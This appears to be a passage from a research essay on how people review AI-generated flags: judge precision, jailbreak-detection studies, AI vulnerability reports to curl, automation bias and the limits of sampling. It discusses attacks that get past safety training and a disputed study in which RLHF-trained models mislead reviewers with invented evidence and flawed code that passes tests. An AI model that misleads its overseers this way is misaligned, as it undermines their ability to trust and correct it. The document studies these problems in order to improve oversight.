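The program usually kept the harmful meaning of the prompts it altered. In a separate sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% still asked for the same harmful thing, compared with 28% of the candidates. The difference arises because models usually answer harmless requests, so a search for prompts that get answered favors those that have become harmless. For example, if 890 of 1,000 altered prompts keep their harmful meaning and the model answers 3% of them, they produce about 27 candidates. If it answers 60% of the other 110, they produce 66. Checking a random sample of the altered prompts would therefore give a developer far too much confidence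 in the flags.

Repeating the test doesn't remove such false alarms. Moshood and colleagues sent each candidate prompt to the model four more times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. That shows the candidates were repeatable, but a harmless request will also get a helpful answer every time.

Although 94% of the flags were unconfirmed, the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine published claims that the researchers could test by looking for compliance with these requests. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another, and did so again in all four repetitions.

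### The same judge can be precise or imprecise

A judge's precision depends on how common failures are, as well as on how often it makes mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with human labels on 600 attempts to get past models' safety training. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not failures and missed 23.6% of the failures. The table applies these rates to the running example's 100,000 outputs.

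| Real failures | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 2,298 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 764 | 2,277 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 15,280 | 1,840 | 89% |

A red-team model that makes failures common can raise precision without any change to the judge. The same judge would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary conversations, where failures are rare. The calculation optimistically assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant. In the 600 attempts, the evaluator wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses about chemical threats but less than 3% in every other field, and it missed a third of the failures in biology.

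*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much larger shifts. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and had one judge flag the responses it rated harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges labelled a selection that was half harmful and half not, and on average did only slightly better than a coin flip. Such judges had agreed closely with people in earlier studies, but here they read text unlike the examples in those studies, because attacks distort a model's wording and each model has its own style. The models and judges are not the best now available, and a current judge might do better.

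Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any response. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false flags, and the attack will almost certainly appear to work. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

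Adding judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, much as a majority of the classifiers in LEST mistook 94 responses for compliance. Collecting more than one flagged response for each behaviour worked better. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of ten flags is real would be

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

if the flags were independent. Flags from the same attack often share a cause, so the true figure is probably lower.

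In Zhang and colleagues' closed loop, changing only the judge moved the failure rate from 28% to 77%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise found that an attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Its method replaces one open-ended verdict with simpler tasks, accepting more missed failures in exchange for fewer false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

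### When a flag repays the time

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing someone a flag:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Besides taking time to check, a false alarm can do damage, for example when a developer believes it and "fixes" code that was correct.

Let p be the probability that the flag is correct, S the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. The flag breaks even when

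pS − V − (1 − p)F = 0.

Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p(S + F) = V + F, so the break-even precision is

p = (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose it takes 10 minutes to check a flag, a false alarm takes another 5 minutes, and a real flag saves 240 minutes of later repair work. The break-even precision is then 15 / 245, or about 6%, which LEST's precision of 6.1% almost exactly matches. If a real flag saves only 30 minutes, the break-even precision rises to 15 / 35, or about 43%, and LEST falls far short.

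Checking can also take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong but turned out, after an hour's investigation, to be right. The table holds the time lost to a false alarm at 5 minutes and varies the other two quantities. All three sets of values are invented.

| Minutes to check | Minutes saved by a real flag | Break-even precision |
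|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 43% |
| 10 | 240 | 6% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 60 | 30 | Impossible |
| 60 | 240 | 27% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 0.65% |

If checking a flag takes an hour and a real one saves half an hour, the reviewer loses time even if every flag is real. A critic that cites the faulty line or supplies a test that reproduces the fault can be more useful than one that is right slightly more often, because its flags are faster to check.

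The saving also has to exclude failures that reviewers would have found anyway. If they would have caught half of them in time without the model, the average saving drops from 240 minutes to 120 and the break-even precision doubles to 12%. The argument's third premise, that enough flags are real, therefore depends on its second, that reviewers would have missed the failures.

### Precision in use, recall in training

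Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision in the reviewer that developers use, because people stop using a reviewer that is wrong too often. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of the faults, but developers are so tired of its false alarms that they read only half its comments and so see 40% of the faults. If another reviewer finds 60% of the faults and developers read 90% of its comments, they will see 54%.

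The balance changes when a model checks code during another model's training. V is close to zero because nobody has to read each flag, and F is close to zero because one false alarm among many thousands of training examples does little harm. The break-even precision is therefore close to zero too, and it makes sense to catch as many mistakes as possible. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start writing overly cautious or stylised code.

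They also report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. If 46% were the reviewer's precision, and each comment took 10 minutes to check plus another 5 when it was wrong, reading the comments would save time overall as long as each correct one saved more than about 28 minutes.

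But a changed line doesn't prove that there was a real fault. The comment may concern style, or the developer may have believed a false claim. Developers may also accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it, especially when Codex can make the edit. Others may agree with a comment but put off the work, so an unchanged line doesn't prove that the comment was wrong. The gap between 46% and 53% may mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people feel less responsible for code they didn't write.

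OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, but according to Trębacz, they still found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. This is one reason the company relies on signals from real use, including reactions to comments. More than 80% of those reactions were positive, but people choose whether to react, and they can do so before anyone has checked whether the comment is correct.

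### When a mostly false list is worth reading

Favoring precision looks wrong when failures are very damaging. If catching a real failure saves 10,000 minutes, roughly a month of one person's work, it is worth reading a list where only about one flag in 670 is real. Recovering from the loss of a customer database could easily take that much work. A reviewer that reports only near-certain failures would leave out many of the flags most worth checking.

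LEST's list would easily pass this test. At 10 minutes each, one person could read all 312 candidates in 52 hours, or less than three hours per confirmed failure. A developer about to release a model to millions of people would probably spend that time to learn that six claims in the system cards were wrong.

Daniel Stenberg makes a related argument about software security in *ignore the slop* (2026). He is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, and some people want the project to disregard vulnerability reports made with AI. He responds that some of those reports describe real vulnerabilities, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed.

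This argument depends on a good estimate of the damage a failure would do. The model that raised the flag often supplies that estimate, and if it rates everything as catastrophic, it can make any list seem worth reading. People need to check its severity ratings as well as its claims of fault.

The formula also treats each flag separately and doesn't account for reviewers' limited hours. At the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, 100,000 outputs containing 100 failures produced about 2,300 false alarms, more than twice the review budget of 1,000. Reading any one of those flags might be better than doing nothing, but reviewers still have to leave most of them unread.

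### Accurate flags can still swamp reviewers

The curl project has had trouble with both bad flags and good ones. It used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, but AI made it easy to produce polished reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes how exhausting it was to reject such reports many times a day, and the project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. In terms of the formula, the harm from each false alarm had grown with the number that came before it.

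Later reports were much more accurate, and there were many of them. Each takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg notes that the better ones take longer. A reviewer can quickly reject a report that cites a nonexistent function, but if the report describes a bug correctly, the reviewer still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, which is harder. Greater precision can therefore increase the time each check takes, which the simple calculation treats as fixed.

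If real and false reports both increase tenfold, precision stays the same but reviewers fall behind. Suppose a team can read 100 reports a month and used to receive 100, ten of them real. It now receives 1,000, 100 of them real. If it reads 100 at random, it will still find about ten real ones but miss about 90 others. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) reports an increase of about this size in security submissions and argues that it is breaking review queues designed never to miss anything. A Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that low-quality AI contributions hit the largest projects hardest. Their maintainers, the people who look after the code, now rank burnout as their top concern.

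Anthropic faces the same shortage of reviewers in its own search for vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by 2 November, about a sixth. They had checked 1,368 of those since 26 August, or about 20 a day. At that pace, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new.

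Reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, a far higher precision than LEST's. But the number confirmed had risen by 1,433 since August, with only 1,368 additional reviews, so some earlier verdicts or the counting method must have changed. The rate could also be lower among the unchecked candidates if reviewers began with the most promising ones.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. Projects can now choose to receive reports that no person has reviewed. The service's description, *OSS Scanner*, explains that human review protects projects from false positives but delays the reports.

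curl signed up, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the first delivery, a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) followed the 34 vulnerability reports published by 9 November. The curl project had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine. Precision was therefore 24% among the decided cases, and it could not exceed 44% even if the project confirmed all nine of the others.

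VulnCheck, a security company, argues that this casts doubt on the 94.2%. But the two figures may measure different things. A report can describe a real bug that curl's maintainers don't consider a vulnerability, while Anthropic's reviewers may have applied a broader standard. curl is also one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so its remaining vulnerabilities may be unusually minor or debatable. Before comparing two precision figures, a reader needs to know who confirmed the failures and what they counted as a failure.

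### Turning flags into a queue

When people can't read every flag, the order of the flags determines what they find. Ranking flags by a score that reflects the probability of a real fault also shows where to stop. The table shows how the running example's 500 flags, 50 of them real, might be distributed after such a ranking. As before, checking a flag takes 10 minutes, a false alarm takes another 5, and a real flag saves 240.

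| Position in the queue | Real flags | Precision | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30 | 30% | 5,850 |
| 101–200 | 12 | 12% | 1,440 |
| 201–300 | 5 | 5% | −275 |
| 301–400 | 2 | 2% | −1,010 |
| 401–500 | 1 | 1% | −1,255 |

Stopping after 200 flags would save 7,290 minutes, while reading the whole list would save only 4,750, even though the list's overall precision of 10% is above the break-even figure of 6%. Whether to continue should depend on the precision of the next batch, not on the average so far. If a real flag saved only 30 minutes, even the first batch would not be worth reading, while at 10,000 minutes even the last batch would be.

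McAleese and colleagues ranked "flawless" answers for review by the scores CriticGPT's reward model gave their critiques. Answers with high-scoring critiques were more likely to contain a problem, and those critiques included fewer invented faults. However, the reward model learned from people's preferences, so a persuasive false critique may also score highly.

Simple information about a flag, such as its subject, can also help reviewers decide what to read first. In the detailed results from Moshood and colleagues, precision in LEST varied greatly by subject. People confirmed 13 of the 43 candidates about violence, but only five of the 209 about discrimination and one of the 60 about self-harm. A reviewer who started with violence would have found 13 of the 19 failures after reading 14% of the list. But nobody knew this in advance, and with so few confirmed cases the pattern might not recur.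 Ranking by probability alone is also risky, because the single self-harm failure would have come near the end, although its consequences could be among the worst.

Ranking by severity moves such cases up the queue, provided someone checks the ratings. In Anthropic's email to curl, the model had rated one of the 45 vulnerabilities as medium and the rest as low. The curl project makes its own assessments, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Each suspected vulnerability first gets a label showing that it needs assessment, which maintainers then replace with a severity label or one for ordinary bugs. The project handles low- and medium-severity cases in public, so anyone can dispute a decision.

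Grouping duplicates saves reviewers from confirming the same failure repeatedly. The 19 confirmed failures in LEST came from only 11 combinations of model and original request, so a queue grouped by those combinations would have listed them as 11 entries. Grouping false alarms can save even more time if one explanation rules them all out. But two flags on the same line of code may describe different faults, so a reviewer should open more than one before closing a large group.

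Duplicates also build up while flags await review. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's public list had two findings marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. It attributes the increase to delay, because the longer a finding sits unread, the more likely someone else is to report it first. People running similar models on the same code tend to find the same bugs. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that outside reports have lost much of their value, since maintainers can run the models themselves and the scarce skill is judging which findings are real.

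GitHub and Microsoft tried judging the flags before they reached maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), one team removed duplicates, then seven researchers verified the remaining problems by hand and proposed fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems.

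A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, had previously needed 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report. At that rate, reading and understanding a thousand raw findings would take 500 to 1,000 hours. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, considers fixing vulnerabilities the bottleneck, so a ready-made fix would help more there. At curl, according to Stenberg, the fix is usually quick and the assessment takes the time, so curl would gain more from evidence that settles whether a flag is real.

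## How reviewers judge what a model has flagged

Evidence that would settle a flag helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Suppose a critic writes that line 4 of a macro deletes the entire row. One reviewer runs the macro on a copy of the sheet, sees the row disappear and marks the output as a failure. Another also marks it as a failure, but without running anything, because the comment seems plausible. Only the first reviewer has confirmed the flag, yet the records show the same verdict for both. The argument's fourth premise, that reviewers judge flagged cases well, holds only if most reviewers behave like the first.

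### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a false claim about line 4 of a macro. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a fault in line 9 of the same macro. Trębacz says that some developers have already begun to rely on the approval of OpenAI's code reviewer in this way, though she does not yet consider the problem prominent.

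*Anchoring* means staying close to the first suggestion one sees. A reviewer who would have rated a fault minor might rate it serious after seeing that a judge rated it critical. The reviewer still disagrees with the judge, but by less than they would have without seeing its rating.

Both effects can be large even among specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was right. Very experienced radiologists were correct 45.5% of the time, compared with 82.3%.

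People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing a recommendation. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. False alarms are a common cause of such distrust, so if nine out of ten flags are wrong, reviewers may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

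### An audit with and without help

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people treat flags about an AI model. Its system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, helps a person try to make a shopping assistant fail. A scenario generator suggests messages to send, called probes. After the conversation, a detector reports any failure it finds, the turn where it happened and its severity. A report generator then drafts a short report from the transcript and the detector's verdict. The person can edit or reject any of these outputs.

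The researchers recruited 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done any red teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures with all three tools and 12 minutes without them. About half started with the tools.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
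| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Turns rated high or critical | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

With help, 30 students had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 did not succeed in either session. Each student tried a wider range of strategies with help, but even without it, the students as a group tried every strategy and covered every type of failure. The tools would therefore add more variety to the work of two or three reviewers than to the work of a large team.

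Six students said the suggestions also narrowed their thinking through a form of anchoring, such as writing their own probes in the style of the generated ones. This imitation may have helped, since students' own probes succeeded 12.9% of the time in the session with help and 4.4% in the session without it. The generated probes succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference from 12.9% could be due to chance.

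The students rarely departed from the detector's assessments. It flagged 275 of the 310 turns, and students recorded the same type of failure on 264 of those and the same severity on 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said they had not spent much time thinking when working with the AI. Others said the detector caught safety problems they would have missed, or complained that it flagged harmless conversations.

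### Fifty-one successes and 275 flags

These figures are hard to reconcile. If students agreed with the detector on 264 turns, why did only 51 probes succeed?

The researchers counted successes from the students' own conclusions, which GPT-5.2 extracted from each student's reflection and final report. It was instructed to count an ambiguous reflection as a success. Nobody independent judged the shopping assistant's replies. In the session with help, the final report was usually the report generator's draft, which drew on the detector's verdict. Some of the rise from 11 successes to 51 may therefore reflect the detector's opinion, recorded as the student's conclusion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could come from better probes or from a change in how students interpreted the replies, and they recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each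 came from.

By this count, the students themselves considered at most 51 of the 275 flags (19%) to be failures. On at least 264 − 51 = 213 turns, a student recorded the detector's type of failure for a probe that counted as unsuccessful. The draft they edited already contained a verdict and labels, so they may have left the detector's labels in place, which would be automation bias. But they may also have used the labels to record what they had been testing for, whether or not the assistant failed. The unaided session supports this reading, because students rated 35 turns there as high or critical while only 11 of their probes succeeded. GPT-5.2 may also have misread some of the conclusions.

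The published figures don't show whether the 96% match on failure type reflects the detector's precision or the students' readiness to accept its output, so the match can't be used to measure either. The design also can't isolate the detector's effect, because all three tools were switched on together. The scenario generator's harsher probes could have caused the jump in high and critical ratings. Showing the detector's output on a random half of the turns, with the other tools unchanged, would separate the detector's effect from the generator's.

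### Contractors who deleted comments

The CriticGPT study gives a more favourable picture of reviewers. For contractors who had the critic's help, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the review form with its comments and recorded what the contractors did with them. Contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but they less often reworded comments or added new ones.

The finished reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, but still more of both than reviews by contractors working alone. The contractors therefore checked the critic's work and removed some false claims, but they made errors of commission by letting others through, including some that they would probably never have made themselves.

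The contractors were experienced programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each answer. The students sent an average of 4.4 probes in 12 minutes, which left less than three minutes to choose each probe, read the reply, consider the flag and file a report. The contractors could also run the code, while the students had no comparable test for whether a product recommendation was harmful to a particular shopper. In related work comparing critiques, OpenAI had more experienced reviewers recheck a sample of each contractor's tasks, typically 14%. Both groups started from text that a model had already filled in, so the prefilled text alone can't explain why the students changed so little.

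Because so many things differed at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered most. Other research suggests that expertise and familiarity with the task matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine that found bias also did this, and their effects were much weaker than those in the other six. Many of those six used online workers with no stake in the task.

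Yet the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise may protect people less when they have no quick way to test a claim. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research consistent with this, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI but reduce it when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A critic that supplies a runnable test may therefore improve reviewers' judgement as well as save them time.

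The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Reviewers could delete one of CriticGPT's comments in a moment, but students would have had to spend part of their 12 minutes rewriting a drafted report.

### Text trained to win approval

Reviewing is harder if training has made wrong text more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has this effect. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

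After training, reviewers approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and they wrote flawed programs that still passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

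Later work casts serious doubt on this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the three settings and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but the size of the effect in normal training remains unknown.

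Even before the disputed training began, reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study were wrong on 41% to 43% of the passage questions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Reviewers had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which hardly anyone can read carefully in that time. Under such limits, reviewers have little chance of confirming anything, even when the text is honest.

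Training a critic on human preferences can also reward it for persuasively flagging problems that don't exist. This is another reason to plant bugs in the code it reviews, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT.

### When failures are rare

A list of flags also changes how often reviewers see a real failure, which affects the share they notice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that it also occurs in clinics. When 1% of cases had cancer, breast-screening readers missed cancers that readers found when half the cases did.

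In the running example, one output in 1,000 is a failure, but one flagged output in ten is. If reviewers still missed 30% of failures at this higher rate, they would recognise 35 of the 50 real failures among the flags. If they missed only 16%, Wolfe's figure, they would recognise 42. In that case, flagging would both bring reviewers more failures and make them less likely to miss each one. These miss rates come from people searching images, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing text or code.

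Most of the evidence suggests that a list rich in failures makes reviewers more willing to report a failure, rather than more attentive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

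A list with more real failures would therefore also make reviewers more likely to accept false flags. Suppose reviewers recognise 42 real failures instead of 35, but the share of the 450 false flags they accept rises from 1% to 5%. They would then accept seven more real failures and about 18 more false flags. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If reviewers miss rare failures mostly because their minds wander, more frequent failures could keep them alert without making them accept more false flags.

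Reviewers' standard for what counts as a failure can also change over time. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would have left out before. Feedback on each item reversed this tendency. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom receive such feedback, so they may start confirming milder problems as a primary model improves. The monthly count of confirmed failures may then fall more slowly than the actual number of failures.

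### Judging before seeing the flag

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the flag. Kunar tested this with 20 untrained participants, who searched 1,000 mammogram images, 100 of them showing a cancer, under each of two conditions. A computer marked the right place on 60 of the images with cancer, the wrong place on 20 and nothing on the other 20. It also put a false mark on a quarter of the healthy images. The marks appeared with the image in one condition, while in the other participants answered first, then saw any marks and answered again.

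Participants who answered first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. They did much better when the mark was in the wrong place, but worse when it was right, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. The overall comparison gave the three kinds of cancer image equal weight, although the mark was right on 60% of the cancer images, so the advantage could shrink or disappear with a more accurate checking model.

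In another experiment, participants could ask to see the marks after their first answer, and did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

The main objection to having reviewers judge flagged AI outputs unaided before they see the flags is the time it takes. If checking a flag takes 10 minutes, 500 flags take about 83 hours. If reviewers first spend 50 minutes judging each output unaided, as the contractors did, the total rises to 500 hours, and most of the time saved by using a model to choose what to review is lost. Adding this step for a random 50 flags would take only about 42 more hours. It would also show how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct first judgement, which is the measure of automation bias that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work,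 recommends.

### Mixing in cases with known answers

Airports test screeners by adding fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and the system notifies screeners immediately when they spot one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar planting improves the search for real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra screens with a planted T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts on the original screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

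Students who searched for both T and O improved most on the letter that appeared more often among the planted cases. A developer who plants macros that delete too many rows should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing invented citations. Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

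Planting only failures could also make reviewers too ready to accept flags. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers had this effect. Planting clean outputs with false flags would work against this, although none of these experiments tested exactly that. It would at least measure how often reviewers accept false flags. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 planted false flags, the rate is 20%. At that rate, a reviewer in the running example would accept 90 of the list's 450 false flags along with 40 real failures, so only 31% of the "confirmed" failures would be real.

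### Warnings and second opinions

Telling people that the machine makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that such a warning helped people who were searching for cancers. Reviewers may stop heeding it, though, after months of mostly correct flags.

There is less evidence that showing disagreements helps reviewers. When a student and the detector differ, the audit system's dashboard keeps both verdicts so that someone else can examine the case. Park and colleagues showed the dashboard to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for an online marketplace, but did not study whether displaying disagreements improved anyone's judgement. Disagreements were also rare, since students differed from the detector on the type of failure in only 11 of the 275 flagged turns.

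Disagreements between reviewers would be more informative if the second reviewer saw neither the flag nor the first verdict. The evidence on whether a second reading catches more rare targets is mixed. Kunar and colleagues found that two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers, while Wolfe and colleagues found no such benefit in their search task. A second reading also doubles the human work, so a developer with a fixed review budget might reserve it for flags where a mistake by the first reviewer would do the most harm.

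## What flagged cases say about the outputs nobody reads

The argument's fifth premise is that people can safely leave unread the outputs that no checking model flagged. Testing this premise requires an estimate of how many failures those outputs contain. A second reading of the flagged outputs can correct the verdicts on them, but even perfect verdicts wouldn't provide that estimate.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

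In the earlier example, there were 100,000 outputs, 100 failures and a review budget of 1,000. Suppose the checking model now flags 900 outputs, including 60 of the failures. Reviewers read all 900 and recognise 90% of the failures among them, so they find 54, compared with about one from random reading.

But the failure rate among the flags, like an attack success rate, doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed 54 of 900 flagged outputs as failures, or 6%. Applying that rate to all 100,000 outputs would give 6,000 failures, 60 times the real number. Assuming that the unflagged outputs contain no failures would give 54, about half the real number. The flagged cases can't show which assumption is closer, because they are compatible with any number of failures among the other 99,100 outputs. If the reviewers' verdicts are right, the flagged cases show only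 that at least 0.054% of all outputs are failures.

The 6% would also change if the checking model flagged more or fewer outputs, even with the same primary model.

A fixed set of difficult cases may not show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues tested this with real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, focusing on kinds of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Tests on these prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54% of the time, close to chance, while a representative sample of recent conversations did so 92% of the time. The comparison covers at most a few dozen changes, but the gap is large.

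One likely reason is that developers correct the failures they know about. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme case in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained five programs to keep a simulated human body standing, then retested each one from the starting positions that had led to falls during training. One program no longer fell from any of those positions but still fell from others, so anyone who tested it only on its past failures would have concluded that it never fell.

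A representative sample can mislead too. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator 1.7 times in 100,000 turns, but the real rate was about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the real product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their predicted rates were no more accurate on average than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

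Selected cases may be more useful for ranking several models, though a ranking doesn't show how often any of them fails. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had models from four companies answer 10,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection, and a judge looked for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, whose scenarios are designed to provoke serious failures. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious failures. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll point out, is that common failures, such as invented facts, drive Petri's overall scores.

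### What a clean random sample rules out

The reviewers in the example have 100 reviews left, and they spend them on unflagged outputs chosen at random. Suppose they find no failures. If the true failure rate among unflagged outputs is r, the chance that n random outputs are all sound is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of r that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

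n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n.

This is the *rule of three*. With 100 clean outputs, the bound is about 3%, which allows nearly 3,000 failures among the 99,100 unflagged outputs. The bound means that if the failure rate were 3% or more, a clean sample would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 3%.

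The real number of unflagged failures is 40, so a sample of 100 unflagged outputs will contain no failures about 96% of the time. If there were 400, the sample would still contain none about 67% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 40, reviewers would have to read about 7,400 outputs without finding a failure, and with 40 failures present they would have only about a 5% chance of doing that.

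The same arithmetic limits much larger tests. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated replies to about 100,000 public conversations, and note that a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. One program trained by Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Testers would have needed more than 300,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the program's training took.

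The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. The bound after 100 clean verdicts rises to 3.3% if they miss 10% of failures, and to 4.2% if they miss 30%, as people did with the rarest targets in Wolfe and colleagues' image searches. Planting some known failures in the random sample would let the developer measure the miss rate and correct for it.

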